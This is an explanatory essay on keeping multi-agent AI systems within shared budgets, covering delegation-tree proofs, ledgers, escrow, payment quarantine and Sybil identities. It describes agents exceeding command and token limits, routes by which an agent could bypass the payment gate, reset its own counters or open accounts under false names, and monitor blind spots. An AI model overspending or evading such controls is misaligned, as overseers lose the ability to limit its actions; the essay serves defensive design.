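The verifier first has to prove that delegation cannot increase the budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction from the bottom of the tree. Each agent's use plus the allowances of the agents it starts must fit within its own allowance. For example, the company could give each of its four copies 125 dollars, of which the copy keeps 25 and gives 20 to each of its five subagents. Each subagent can use at most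 20 dollars, so a copy and its subagents can use at most $25 + 5 \times 20 = 125$, and the whole group can use at most 500. Software can check such a plan in one pass before it calls any model. If an agent later decides to start another, the software has to repeat the check.

A proof about a design may not hold for the program that implements it. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that splits a budget whenever one agent hands work to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with 125 dollars could have given a child agent minus 75 dollars and ended up with 200. The developers fixed this by requiring all amounts to be finite and non-negative, but a proof that assumed non-negative budgets could easily have missed the mistake.

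The verifier also has to prove that no single act uses more of the budget than the amount charged for it. In an experiment reported in *Agent Contracts*, the agents' shares stayed within the total budget in all 50 trials. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, because the monitor received the token count for each model call only after the call had finished.

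Proving that the agents will never do anything dangerous would be far harder. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that no algorithm can decide this for every agent that can run arbitrary programs. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide it in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Nayebi proves a similar impossibility for corrigibility, though he finds that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together.

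A spending limit avoids most of this difficulty because the verifier does not have to predict what the agents will try to buy. It has to prove that the software between the agents and the money refuses any charge that would take the group's total above 500 dollars, and that no other route to the money exists. This guarantees only that the group does not overspend, so the agents may still waste all 500 dollars.

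### Comparing four scopes

A limit of 500 dollars a day permits very different totals depending on whose spending it covers. The last two columns of the table show the permitted total after the company starts one more subagent or one more copy.

| One limit of $500 for | The 24 agents may spend | With another subagent | With another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each instance | $12,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
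| Each copy with its subagents | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| The principal | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| The model, split equally among 1,000 users | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

A limit per instance is attractive because it works without communication. An agent that has lost contact with the others can still refuse a $5,000 order. But a limit that works in a small trial can fail as the fleet grows, even if nobody changes it. In the simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*, the same caps on individual agents kept a fleet of ten within its tolerance, but let a fleet of 200 reach 9.7 times the tolerance and a fleet of 1,000 reach 48 times.

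Giving each copy and its subagents one spending limit makes sense if each copy works for a different client and spends that client's money. But if all four copies spend the same company's money, an employee who finds 2,000 dollars too little can raise the total limit by starting a fifth copy.

A single limit for the principal prevents its agents from raising total spending by multiplying. This is the strongest argument for any of the four scopes when the harm is overspending. But every purchase then depends on one count, and the limit also blocks useful work. In the same simulation, a sudden price rise made many agents want to buy at once, and a budget equal to the fleet's tolerance allowed only 14 percent of those purchases.

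A limit for the whole model is impractical for ordinary spending, because 50 cents is not enough to buy a box of gloves. But it is the only one of the four limits that can detect a single fault making thousands of customers' agents do the same thing, so it is suited to catching such faults and setting emergency ceilings.

A company can also combine scopes. *The Irreversibility Budget* gives each agent, workflow and customer its own ledger, and allows an act only if it fits within all three. The purchasing agents could have limits of 100 dollars for each agent, 200 for each copy with its subagents, and 500 for the company. A faulty agent could then waste at most 100 dollars, and a faulty copy with its subagents at most 200. Blycha and colleagues similarly cap approval requests both for each agent and for the whole collection.

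The four limits of 200 deliberately add up to 800 so that a busy copy can use what a quiet one leaves. This makes the company-wide check indispensable. With layered limits, however, an urgent order for 150 dollars will fail at the agent's own limit even if the company has 400 left. Someone also has to choose all these numbers and revise them as the work changes. For the purchasing agents, the layers seem worth the trouble, as long as the company's limit still applies when someone relaxes a lower one.

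### A budget for expected violations

The company may want to limit broken rules as well as dollars. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a budget for the number of violations to expect from a whole fleet of agents. Before each action, software estimates the probability $\pi_j$ that the action would break rule $j$, given what the agent has already done and a record that covers all the agents. It combines the estimates into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

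$$v = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j).$$

If an email has a 2 percent chance of breaking a privacy rule and a 3 percent chance of breaking an approval rule, $v$ is 4.94 percent. The value at the last step of a task is the task's score, $v_T$. The company then tries to get as much useful work done as it can while keeping

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{agents}}\;\sum_{\text{tasks}} v_T\right]\le B.$$

With $B = 0.1$, the company accepts an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks among those finishing at any moment. If each task has a score of 0.004, 25 tasks use up the budget. A separate limit of 0.004 for each task would allow a thousand such tasks, with four expected violations.

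The common record also reveals violations that no single agent commits. In one example, a bank separates its advisers from its traders. An adviser's agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trader's agent for help. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the adviser's agent may now hold information from both sides.

Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments. In the software they describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them as probabilities. If the true rate of violations is five times the estimate, a budget of 0.1 expected violations allows 0.5. The expected number also doesn't show whether violations are likely to happen together. If 25 tasks, each with a score of 0.004, all fail together or not at all, the company has a 0.4 percent chance of 25 violations at once, but the expected number is still 0.1.

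They don't specify how to count a subagent's violations. Suppose a parent's task scores 0.004 and the parent delegates work to five subagents whose tasks score 0.01 each. If the company ignores the subagents, the total is 0.004, and any agent can lower its score by delegating its riskiest work. If each task counts once, the total is 0.054. If the parent's score includes its subagents' scores and these also count separately, the total is 0.104, and this one job exceeds the budget of 0.1.

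Under the group rule, each task should count once, whoever performs it, which gives 0.054. Kaptein and colleagues think the answer depends on how an organisation wants to attribute responsibility across its agents. That is true of blame, and the company can decide separately whether the parent chose its subagents badly, but the count doesn't depend on it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a subagent report back the most sensitive data it has handled and any information barriers it has touched, so that the software can judge the parent's next action properly. They do not specify which tasks should stop when the budget runs out.

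### Harms that do not add up

A shared budget works well for money and messages because their effect depends mostly on the total. Two $50 purchases cost as much as one $100 purchase, and 2,000 unwanted emails are about as annoying from twenty agents as from one.

Other acts need a dollar value before anyone can add them up. A draft order and a signed long-term contract may be for the same amount, but the company can cancel only the draft order. *The Irreversibility Budget* therefore charges each act against the budget for the loss likely to remain after refunds and other remedies. In its simulation, the average remaining loss is 25 percent of the purchase price, and the charge is a more cautious 52 percent. At that rate, a budget of 250,000 dollars allows orders worth about 480,000. If all the orders are with one supplier that goes bankrupt and refunds nothing, the company loses 480,000 dollars,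 nearly twice its budget. The paper calls pricing such shared causes of loss the central open problem.

A budget is unsuitable if one act can do unacceptable and permanent damage. If an agent could delete the only copy of a hospital's patient records, a budget of one deletion a month would permit it, however many agents shared the budget. The first disclosure of a secret may do nearly all the harm, so counting every disclosure equally would understate the harm of the first and overstate that of later ones. A ban is better for such acts. If the act is sometimes necessary, someone outside the group should have to approve each case.

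The probabilities of such an act can still be added. If each of 24 agents has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the records, the chance that at least one does is at most 2.4 percent, even if their mistakes are related. But the company should not let the group save up unused risk. Otherwise, a group allowed a 0.1 percent risk per day could wait 30 days and then take a single action with a 3 percent chance of disaster.

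Guarantees about averages have the same weakness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable-utility penalty by adjusting its weight as results come in, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That limit is useful for mistaken refunds, since a company can survive many of them, but it does not help if the first bad outcome destroys the records.

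Some harms arise only when acts combine. For example, one agent may publish the first half of a password and another the second half. Each act may count as zero harm on its own, so adding them up would never exhaust the group's harm budget. To prevent such harms, the group needs a shared record of what its members have done and a rule that forbids the combination.

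## Keeping one count across many agents

A limit of 500 dollars a day for all 24 purchasing agents works only if a program keeps the running total and can stop any purchase that would exceed it. It isn't enough for each agent to track its own spending. *Global Coherence* proves this for any budget shared by two or more agents, generalising the case in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each validly spends 6, for a total of 12. If nothing has been spent yet, each agent may spend the whole budget $B$, so two agents can spend $2B$ together.

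The proof uses a test from database research. Two computers can change shared data without contacting each other if combining their changes never breaks a rule that each of them has kept. The rule that an account must not fall below zero passes this test if the computers only make deposits, but not if they make withdrawals, because the account may cover either of two withdrawals but not both. A spending limit is a rule about withdrawals, so the agents need either some contact or a different arrangement of the budget.

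### A team that could see its total

Showing agents their running total may not be enough to keep them within a shared limit. *Global Coherence* reports an experiment with a team of three agents, all running on gpt-6-sol: a planner, an executor that ran commands and a verifier that checked the result. The team was allowed 20 commands in total. Without help, it exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When software showed the agents the live total, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five runs still went over 20. When the software kept the count and refused the 21st command, all five runs stopped at exactly 20, and the team's average score on the task did not fall.

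The sample is small, with one model, one task and five runs for each arrangement. The software predictably enforced the limit, since it refused the extra commands. Seeing the total was not enough to keep the agents within the limit, even for a team with a planner and a verifier, and this result is more informative. Another model might stay within the limit more often when it can see the total, but a company would have to test this for every model it uses, whereas refusing extra commands works with any model.

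The software also has to count the right thing. In an earlier round of 27 runs, enforcement made no difference, because the software checked an internal record that the task already kept within limits. The teams ran between 22 and 67 shell commands without being stopped. A company could make the same mistake with a ledger that counts calls to its purchasing tool but misses orders that agents place on a supplier's website.

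Better reasoning does not help an agent that cannot see the total. In another experiment in the paper, the model had to name the current version of a setting from a log whose last entry was hidden, which left three possible answers. It got between 12 and 17 of 40 tasks right, about as many as it would by guessing, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a second agent or took a vote over five attempts. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact raised the score to 40. A purchasing agent that doesn't know what 23 others have bought today is in the same position.

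### Ledgers and escrow

A ledger solves the problem by checking every purchase against one authoritative record. It has to check the balance and deduct the purchase in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents can both read that 100 dollars remain and each spend 100. The record may not reveal the error. Zhu and Wang describe two disconnected copies of a record, each showing one remaining unit. An agent at each copy spends the unit and changes the balance to zero. When the copies reconnect, both show zero, although the agents have spent two units.

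A ledger also has to record how much remains, not only whether anything does. If the software in the team experiment had recorded only that some of the 20 commands were left, it could not have distinguished ten remaining commands from one, and would have had to refuse any request for five at once. The record can still be small. For example, a balance of up to 500 dollars, stored in cents, fits in 16 bits.

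Escrow avoids the central record by dividing the budget beforehand into exclusive shares $B_i$. Each agent checks only that its own spending $s_i$ stays within its share, and the total then cannot exceed the budget:

$$\sum_i s_i \le \sum_i B_i = B.$$

In a later round of the team experiment, the executor could run 14 commands and the verifier 6, and none of the five runs exceeded 20 commands in total. The team scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.87 with the ledger, but the scores are not directly comparable because the ledger runs also had to pass an extra check on the verifier's approval. Another version also prevented overruns by refusing any command that would leave fewer than five remaining, but it left part of the budget unused.

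Both remedies are much older than AI agents. Banks have long checked a ledger balance before releasing money. Escrow comes from 1980s database research on numbers that many users want to change at once, such as the stock of a popular product. If each user locks the number in turn, everyone else has to wait. The escrow method sets aside the amount that each transaction might need and lets other transactions use the rest. Zhu and Wang build on this method, and on later databases that let each disconnected copy subtract up to a set amount.

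Operating systems have had to deal with programs that copy themselves. On Unix-like systems, an administrator can limit the memory or processor time of each process, which is a running program. A process can start a copy of itself, and the copy inherits the limit but gets its own count. If the limit is 1 gigabyte of memory per process, a program that runs as 24 processes may use 24 gigabytes, just as 24 agents with 500 dollars each may spend 12,000 dollars.

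Linux has therefore also had control groups since 2008. The administrator sets one limit for a group, and any process that a member starts joins the group automatically and stays in it even if its parent ends. If the limit is 1 gigabyte of memory, all 24 processes share it, and when they run out, the system frees some of their memory or kills one of them. Groups can contain other groups, and a process then has to fit within the limits of every group it is in, much like the layered budgets for agents, copies and the company.

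Control groups show that software can count copies by descent without defining what each copy is for. But they work because the operating system starts every process, so none can start without joining a group. No comparable system tracks every AI agent that a company's agents might start on other firms' computers.

### Budgets down a delegation tree

When agents start subagents, escrow can apply at every level. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (May 2026) requires an agent's own cost and its children's budgets to fit within its own budget. For an agent $A$ with budget $B_A$, own cost $c_A$ and children $k$, this means

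$$c_A + \sum_k B_k \le B_A.$$

The induction that bounds the whole tree is short. Let $T_A$ be everything that $A$ and all the agents below it use. An agent without children uses only its own cost, so $T_A = c_A \le B_A$. Now take an agent whose children all satisfy $T_k \le B_k$. Then

$$T_A = c_A + \sum_k T_k \le c_A + \sum_k B_k \le B_A.$$

The same step applies to its parent, and so on up to the top, so the total stays within the first agent's budget however many levels and subagents there are. A subagent that fails and tries again draws on the same budget, so retries do not enlarge the total.

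The rule has to include the agent's own spending as well as its children's budgets. Otherwise, a copy with 125 dollars could give all of it to its subagents and then spend another 125 itself, and four such copies and their subagents could spend 1,000 dollars. This is easy to overlook when planning. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent with a limit of 100 tool calls gives all 100 to three subagents, so under the rule it cannot make any itself.

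The paper's software tracks six quantities separately, including tokens, tool calls, seconds and retries, so spare time cannot make up for a shortage of tokens. It checks the plan before any model runs, whereas a monitor that checks only during the work would detect an overcommitted plan after some subagents had started.

An agent can exceed its share of a budget even when the shares add up correctly. *Agent Contracts* (January 2026) reports 50 trials in which a researcher, an analyst and a reporter agent shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. Their allocations never totaled more than that, but in one trial an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the team would have used 116,000.

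A monitor that receives the token count only after each call can prevent the next call but not shorten the current one. Such a monitor is still useful against agents that get stuck. *Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A check between calls would have stopped them at most one call past the limit.

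To keep the limit exact, the software has to reserve the most that a call could cost before it starts and return the rest afterwards. Most providers let the caller cap the length of a model's answer, which makes this possible. The proof for delegation trees assumes something stronger, namely that every tool call has a fixed and known cost. If costs vary, it limits only the average. The May 2026 paper adds a bound for this case. If an agent takes at most $n$ steps, each step costs at most $M$, and the expected total is within the budget, the chance of exceeding the budget by $t$ or more is at most

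$$\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{nM^2}\right).$$

With the paper's figures of 50 steps and 6,000 tokens a step, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens has at most a 1 in 67,000 chance of using twice its budget. For a 20 percent overrun, however, the formula only limits the chance to 64 percent. Because the bound can't rule out ordinary overruns, it is much better to reserve the maximum when the budget is money.

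### The payment that arrives late

Even exact shares fail if the software refunds a payment that later goes through, as with the 300-dollar payment earlier. Zhu and Wang's example has a budget of two paid calls, one for agent A and one for agent B. The table compares what happens under a rule that refunds a payment after a timeout and under their rule, which keeps the payment charged until there is proof.

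| Step | Refund after a timeout | Keep charged until proof |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its call | 1 spent, 1 left | 1 spent, 1 left |
| A sends its request and the reply gets lost | 1 spent, 1 reserved | 1 spent, 1 in quarantine |
| A's request times out | 1 spent, 1 left again | 1 spent, 1 in quarantine |
| B asks for a second call | Approved, 2 spent | Refused |
| A's first call completes | 3 calls on a budget of 2 | 2 calls on a budget of 2 |

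Each sum in the middle column looks right at the time. To prevent the extra call, Zhu and Wang keep every unit of the budget in exactly one of six states:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{spent} + \text{written off} = \text{issued}.$$

An agent that wants to buy something first reserves the most the purchase could cost, say 60 dollars. Before the request leaves, the software moves the 60 dollars into quarantine and attaches a signed permit. The payment gateway rejects new requests that lack this permit. If the gateway returns a signed receipt for 45 dollars, 45 count as spent and 15 become available again. If the request times out, the 60 dollars stay in quarantine. Money moving from one agent's record to another's is in transit, and neither agent can spend it.

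The order of these steps matters if the software crashes. If it quarantines the money and crashes before sending the request, 60 dollars are stuck needlessly. If it sent the request first and then crashed, it could leave a payment that no record covers. Zhu and Wang accept the stuck money as the lesser problem. That seems right for a hard limit, though a company with an unreliable network may end up with much of its budget in quarantine.

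To release the money, the company needs proof that the payment did not happen and never will. The gateway first puts up a "fence", after which it rejects any new request under the old authority. It then certifies that it had not accepted the request before the fence went up, because a payment accepted even a second earlier may still go through. If the gateway cannot provide this proof, the money stays in quarantine or the company writes it off. A receipt that turns up later explains what happened but does not make the money available again.

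Two common safeguards do not solve the problem by themselves. Many payment systems recognise a repeated request by its identifying key and return the earlier result instead of paying twice. This prevents duplicates of one purchase, but two different purchases have different keys and can still use the same 60 dollars. The company could also cancel the extra purchase afterwards, but the supplier may refuse or charge a fee, and the agents will already have exceeded the limit.

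Zhu and Wang had a program explore all 16,592 states that a version of the design with two units and two agents could reach, and it found no overspending. When they added a refund after a timeout, it found a failure within a few steps. They also ran a small prototype through ten sequences of events, killing its processes nine times at awkward moments, and the count stayed correct in all ten. The tests used no language models, which is reasonable for checking whether the accounting survives crashes. But the prototype is simpler than the design and cannot move budget between separate records or merge two agents' budgets, so the only evidence for those parts is the proofs and some small exhaustive checks.

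### Agents that lose contact

Zhu and Wang prove that agents cannot safely keep buying with shared, unassigned money when a network failure stops them from reaching each other or the ledger.

Suppose two agents, one in a northern warehouse and one in a southern one, know that 100 dollars of the budget remain, and then the connection between them fails. The company wants either agent to be able to spend the 100 dollars in an emergency, so if only one of them gets an urgent order, that agent has to approve it. If both get an urgent order on the same afternoon, each sees exactly what it would see if the other had none, so both approve and together they spend 200 dollars.

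A cleverer program can't avoid this, since neither agent has information that would distinguish the cases. Having the agents decide at random makes an overrun less likely but can't rule it out. The company has to give up one of its two wishes. If it assigns the 100 dollars to the northern agent beforehand, that agent can buy during the failure, but the southern agent has to refuse even if the money goes unused. Agents that lose contact can therefore spend only the shares they already hold.

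When two branches of work meet at one reviewer, outdated records can lead the reviewer to count the same money twice. Suppose one subagent returned its 100-dollar share to its parent but kept the old certificate, and the parent then gave the same 100 dollars to the other subagent. If both subagents hand over their certificates and the reviewer adds them, the reviewer appears to have 200 dollars.

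To prevent this, Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a set of individual units, as if each dollar had a serial number. The software merges two claims only if both are current and they have no units in common, and it cancels the old claims in the same step that creates the new one. When Zhu and Wang removed these two checks from a small model with four units, the agents ended up with claims to eight units. In practice, a reviewer should never add up balances that other agents report to it.

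### Ledger, escrow or both

A company can also combine the two remedies by allocating small shares from a ledger and letting each agent request more when its share runs out.

| | Ledger | Escrow | Small shares from a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the central record | For every purchase | Only to set or move shares | When a share runs out |
| Money that lies idle | Only reserved or quarantined amounts | Everything that quiet agents do not use | At most the current shares of quiet agents |
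| If the connection fails | Nobody can buy | Each agent can use up its share | Each agent can use up its current share |
| If an agent crashes | Its unfinished purchases stay charged | Its whole share may be stuck | Its current share may be stuck |

In the mixed design, larger shares reduce how often the copies contact the ledger, but can leave more money unused. Suppose the four copies of the purchasing agent spend 500 dollars in orders of 5 dollars each. With a pure ledger, they contact it 100 times. With shares of 25 dollars, they contact it 20 times, but when the ledger runs out and one copy cannot get another share, the other three may still hold up to 75 dollars between them. With one share of 125 dollars each, they contact it 4 times, and the other three may hold up to 375 dollars. In general, with $c$ copies and shares of $q$ dollars, the number of contacts is inversely proportional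 to $q$, and the other copies can hold up to $(c-1)q$ dollars when one runs out.

Pure escrow has a further drawback if agents may start subagents as they go, because someone has to set aside shares for subagents that may never exist. Moving an unused share requires contact and, if the agent holding it has crashed, a fence that stops the agent from coming back and spending the money.

A ledger rarely slows agents enough to justify avoiding one. A typical request in Zhu and Wang's prototype took about 10 to 12 milliseconds on a single computer, including the time to start the database program. A call to a language model usually takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the check would add little delay. A remote ledger would take longer to respond, and one that serves many thousands of agents could become a bottleneck.

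The more serious weakness is that the ledger can become unreachable. The company then has to decide whether its agents stop buying or carry on without checking the total. They should stop by default, because if they carry on, anyone who can disrupt the connection can switch off the limit.

For 24 agents that make perhaps a few dozen purchases a day, a ledger with a small amount of escrow seems best. The company could give each of the four copies 20 dollars for urgent orders and keep the other 420 in the ledger. A copy could then still buy a box of gloves if the connection fails, and the total could never exceed 500 dollars. A fleet of delivery robots that often lose their signal would need much larger shares. An agent with a predictable task, such as paying for a monthly subscription, may need only a fixed share and no ledger.

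Whichever design the company chooses, it should also tell the agents how much is left. In the team experiment, showing the live total cut the number of commands by more than half but did not prevent overruns. An agent that knows it has 30 dollars left can choose a cheaper supplier instead of risking an hour's work on an order that the gateway refuses.

### What the proofs assume

The most important assumption is that every act passes through the gate, so no agent has another way to pay. Wang (2026) describes *AESP*, a protocol for AI agents that spend a person's money, and states that its guarantee is void if an agent can reach the signing function without going through the program that checks the rules.

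In the protocol, the checking program and the signing key are kept in a separate compartment that the agent can contact only by message. The program reads the amount and the recipient from the payment itself, because an attacker could trick the agent into describing a 900-dollar payment as one of 9 dollars. It sends any payment it cannot read to a human. It also stores the spending counters where the agent cannot write to them, because an agent that could reset its own counter could spend without limit.

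The proofs also depend on an enforceable maximum charge. If a supplier may add charges later, no reservation is certain to be large enough, and Zhu and Wang do not offer a hard limit for such a supplier. If a service's receipt reports only part of what it will charge, the proof covers only the reported amount. The final invoice may also include taxes, tokens that the provider does not show and charges for cancelled requests.

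Suppliers differ in what they can confirm. Some can reject outdated requests and reliably confirm whether they accepted a particular one, which is enough for the full guarantee. Others issue receipts but cannot rule out that a missing payment will still go through, so the company may have to leave money in quarantine indefinitely. With suppliers that provide no evidence, the company has only the agent's own report of what it spent. It can keep its internal accounts consistent but has no guarantee about its actual spending, so it would make sense to limit agents to small prepaid amounts with these suppliers.

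The software must also recognise when requests that arrive by different routes are for the same purchase. Suppose an agent orders pumps through a supplier's website, gets no reply and tries again through the supplier's programming interface. If the two requests have different keys, the supplier may deliver twice. Conversely, if the software treats two separate orders for identical pumps as one order and a retry, it charges the budget once for two deliveries. Zhu and Wang therefore give every purchase its own identity, even when two purchases have the same contents.

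Finally, the records must survive a crash, and budgets, permits and receipts must be impossible to forge. Banks already meet these requirements, and a company can usually buy software that does. Controlling every route to the money is harder, because each new tool, password or supplier account may open another. The company should regularly compare its bank and card statements with the ledger, since a payment that appears only on the statements shows that some route bypasses the gate. This comparison covers only accounts the company knows about, and an agent that opens an account under a false name gets a new ledger with a full budget.

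## Finding one actor behind many identities

A ledger adds up purchases by name, so a limit on each buyer works only if nobody can buy under two names. Suppose the government limits each buyer to 1,000 pumps a month. A speculator who opens ten accounts with the supplier in ten names can buy 10,000 pumps a month while each account stays within the limit. Computer scientists call these names Sybil identities.

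Mr Costa's employer starts its own 24 agents and can keep a list of them. This makes its task easier than that of suppliers, governments and AI developers, which have to count the acts of parties they don't know.

### The Sybil result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a computer can determine very little about how many strangers are communicating with it. It receives only their identities, such as cryptographic keys, and anyone can make a new key. If no trusted authority vouches for the identities, the only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one of them could not do alone.

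For example, the computer could send each identity a different puzzle that takes an ordinary machine all of its power to solve in time. But an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ participants. A speculator whose machine is 50 times as fast as the slowest honest buyer's can pass as 50 buyers. Harder puzzles would not help, because they would shut out the slowest honest buyers first.

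The computer also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, one machine can solve a puzzle, register a name, and reuse the same computing power to register any number of other names.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker who already has ten identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can gain multiple identities if members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten, and each group will vouch for the identity it tested. In general, with $C$ honest members and $q$ vouchers required, this attacker gets $\lfloor C/q \rfloor$ identities.

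Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the identities at once, and more participants must vouch for an identity than are dishonest or faulty. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

Copies of AI agents make it easier for one person to pose as many. Someone posing as 50 customers used to have to write 50 sets of emails and remember what each customer had said. Now 50 copies of an agent can do this, each with its own history. A limit on strangers therefore has to depend on something that copying does not produce, such as a passport or money.

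As with A-corps, a fee for each identity deters nobody if the extra allowance is worth more than the fee. A deposit is better than a one-off fee because it ties up money for as long as the identity exists. Douceur makes the same point about tests of storage space, where the computer can keep asking for pieces of the data it sent, so the space stays occupied. If each pump account needed a deposit of 5,000 dollars, ten accounts would tie up 50,000 dollars until the speculator closed them. A rich speculator could still afford more accounts than a poor one, and a small clinic might struggle to afford one.

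Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on whoever allocates the addresses. A supplier that allows one account per phone number similarly depends on the phone companies. If a phone company starts to give away numbers by the thousand, the limit fails even though the supplier's rule has not changed.

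### Identity checks and registers of owners

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities completely. But the certifying authority must make sure that each actor gets exactly one certificate, and Douceur offers no method for this. In practice, this requires manual or in-person checks, which are expensive and slow for a large system. The authority also has to discover and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

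Banks already check the documents of people who open accounts, and they commonly ask companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Some countries also keep registers of these owners. British companies, for example, generally have to name anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes. If the speculator's ten names are ten companies and the register lists him as the owner of each, the supplier can count their orders together.

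Britain's register of company owners is less useful if an owner spreads his shares among friends. If four friends hold 25 percent each, none of them exceeds the threshold for being listed. British law treats shares that a friend holds for him as his own, but the register shows this only if somebody reports it. Registers also leave out many companies. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its federal register.

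A passport check has a similar gap. If the speculator pays ten students to open accounts, every passport is genuine and belongs to a different person. The check proves that ten people exist, but not that they make their own decisions. It is still useful because the speculator has to find and pay a willing person for each account, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

### Identifiers for AI agents

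In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for particular instances of AI systems. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to find information about it. Standards bodies took up the subject in earnest in 2026.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with a concept paper in February. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to connect it to the human who authorises the agent's acts. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre in charge, still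 describes the project as a potential one and invites more comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name that US agencies now use for AI.)

The first phase would cover agents inside companies, where the companies can see and control them, and would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start, but the Sybil problem is about those external agents.

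The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its 127th meeting. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital-identity specialist Heather Flanagan (2026) recounts that one session dealt with an old ambiguity in existing standards, which have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. If all 24 purchasing agents present the identifier of their software, a supplier counts them as a single customer, together with the agents of every other company that uses the same product. The supplier counts 24 customers if each agent presents an identifier for its own instance.

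An identifier can show that an agent is the same one that called yesterday, provided that nobody has stolen its key. Whether it also helps count the actors behind many identities depends on who issues it. Leibo and colleagues want every agent to have a stable "address", so that people can reach it and hold it to its obligations even when nobody can identify its owner. They suggest either registering the agent with a trusted authority or giving it a cryptographic address. A registrar can refuse to register the same actor twice, but anyone can generate a thousand cryptographic addresses in moments.

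### Signed delegation records

A chain of signed records can show a supplier whom an agent is buying for. Suppose a company signs a statement that the agent with key A may spend 125 dollars until Friday. That agent then signs a statement that the subagent with key B may spend 20 of the 125 dollars. When the subagent orders gloves, it sends the supplier both statements. The supplier checks the signatures back to the company and adds the order to the company's total, even if it has never dealt with this subagent.

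*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines delegation records with a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent usually behaves, and a cryptographic identity. The behaviour record should expose an owner who registers one model and secretly runs another. Each delegation has a time limit and ties the agent's acts to a responsible human.

Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost, and one threat they list is a "Sybil swarm" of agents that each have a valid identity. Delegation records alone do not stop such a swarm, because a valid credential shows that its holder has permission but doesn't show whether that holder is related to any other. If the speculator signs as ten companies, the supplier receives ten valid chains leading to ten principals. The supplier can use the records to reliably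 group the agents under each principal, but needs an identity check to find out that one man controls all ten companies.

Fingerprinting the model does not fill this gap, because unrelated buyers may share a model and the speculator could run a different one for each of his companies. The collateral that Ramil and colleagues propose attaching to agents' acts is more promising, because each extra identity would tie up money. But they designed it mainly to pay for damage, and deterring false identities may require a different amount.

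### Inferring a common actor

An investigator can also look for things that supposedly separate accounts have in common, such as a payment card, a network connection or a daily pattern of activity. This requires no cooperation from the people behind the accounts, but it shows only how likely the accounts are to be connected. As with investors who act in concert, the evidence is usually circumstantial.

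Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports the largest such case an AI developer has made public so far, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes the accounts to three Chinese AI companies, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to do this, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

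| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, matching patterns and timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted public product plans |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have allowed 24 million in total, so Anthropic could find the campaigns only by looking across accounts.

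Shared payment methods and timing can link accounts to one another, but not to the actor behind them. To identify that actor, Anthropic relied largely on metadata, which is information about a request rather than its content. In DeepSeek's case, the metadata led to particular researchers. An employee can act without the employer's knowledge, so attributing the accounts to the company takes a further step. A private project seems unlikely when there are millions of exchanges, as there were for Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. But Anthropic did not include the metadata in its post, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

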